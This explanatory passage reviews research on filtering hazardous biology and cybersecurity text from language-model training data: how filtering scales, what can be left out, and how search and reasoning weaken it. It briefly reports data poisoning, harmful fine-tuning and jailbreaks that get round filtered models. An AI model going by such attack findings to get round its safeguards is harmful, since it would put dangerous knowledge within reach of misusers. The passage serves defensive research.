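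Wallace and colleagues suggest a more hopeful reading of their result, that if halving the biology text had little effect, an attacker may gain little by adding more. They did not test this by training gpt-oss on the documents the filter had removed, which they list as a limitation. Their worst-case estimate may therefore be too low.

### Do larger models need better filters?

Results from 2026 suggest that filtering works better as models grow. Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger filtered models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects, but kept up on everything else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports an even larger effect from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained without medical tokens would have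 needed about 7,000 times as much computing to match an ordinary model on medicine.

There is a plausible reason for the trend. A small model spends most of its training learning how language works, which it can do from any text. A large model has already learned this, so more of its later improvement on medical text comes from learning medicine, which filtering prevents.

There is weaker evidence that filtered models also resist retraining better as they get larger. Roland and colleagues retrained every model on the same small amount of text, so larger models received less retraining relative to their original training. They also ran each experiment only once for models with 2 billion or more weights.

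A filter's mistakes may also matter more for larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of bad documents in training data, which found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as the model grows. If the same is true of hazardous documents that slip through by accident, a filter that misses one in 50 becomes less adequate as the training data grows, because it misses more documents in total.

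The models in these experiments are all much smaller than leading ones. Even gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. No public study appears to have compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a model that size, though large companies could afford to train both and some say they filter their data.

### Which knowledge can be left out

Filtering seems to work best on whole scientific or technical fields. Virology has its own journals and vocabulary, so a filter can find most of the relevant text, and a model is unlikely to learn the details from other text. Casper and colleagues report that attempts to leave out narrower scientific topics have been less durable. The likely reason is that the model is still trained on closely related material and can infer some of what was removed, much as someone who has studied most of organic chemistry can work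 out a good deal of a missing chapter.

General attitudes are even harder to filter out. Other researchers have removed toxic and harmful text from training data, hoping to produce politer and safer models. When O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models, the filtered versions were not consistently better at resisting harmful fine-tuning. Some filtered models have even been easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some harmful text to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for general attitudes. A model can't guess the details of a laboratory technique, but it can be rude or attempt whatever a user asks without knowing any rare facts.

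Software security is hard to unlearn selectively, and it may also be the hardest subject to filter, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming. A filter could remove articles about break-ins, but a model that understands how a web server works can still look for mistakes in the server's code. OpenAI's worst-case study gives this some support. Extra training on hacking exercises barely improved gpt-oss, and most of its failures had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too early. A developer can't filter out general skills like persistence and tool use without ruining the model for other work.

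The removable cybersecurity module does not yet show otherwise, because Roland and colleagues trained it on research papers and measured how well the model predicted more of them. A model could become much worse at predicting security papers and still be good at finding flaws in software. The researchers accept that there may be no way to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from useful ones when they overlap substantially.

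### Search tools and stronger reasoning

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked knowledge that had been removed from their training data, but they could still use it when it was supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from a language model, and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Circuit-Breaking reduced their ability to use it, so filtering and Circuit-Breaking complement each other, but no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried.

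Unlearning has the same weakness, which matters more when a model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could look up easily found hazardous information without the model's help. That is true of finding a paper, but the argument is less convincing when the person also has to understand it. A novice may need someone to explain the methods, connect several papers and answer questions when something goes wrong, and a filtered model with good general knowledge could do some of this. In OpenAI's study, much of the improvement in biology came from web browsing.

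Better reasoning could also weaken the effect of filtering, though more slowly. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come after the initial training, including from letting a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers. Filtering the initial training data does not limit these gains. As with unlearning, a model that reasons well may deduce some of the missing information. It is less likely to deduce how a particular virus behaves in a particular animal, because scientists had to discover that by experiment. Filtering should therefore remain effective longest for experimental results that are hard to find outside the specialist literature.

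Because a filtered model relies on documents for hazardous knowledge, the supplier of a hosted model could train one filtered model, keep the hazardous literature in a separate database and open that database only to approved laboratories. The developer of an open-weight model can't control access this way, because whoever runs the model decides which documents to give it.
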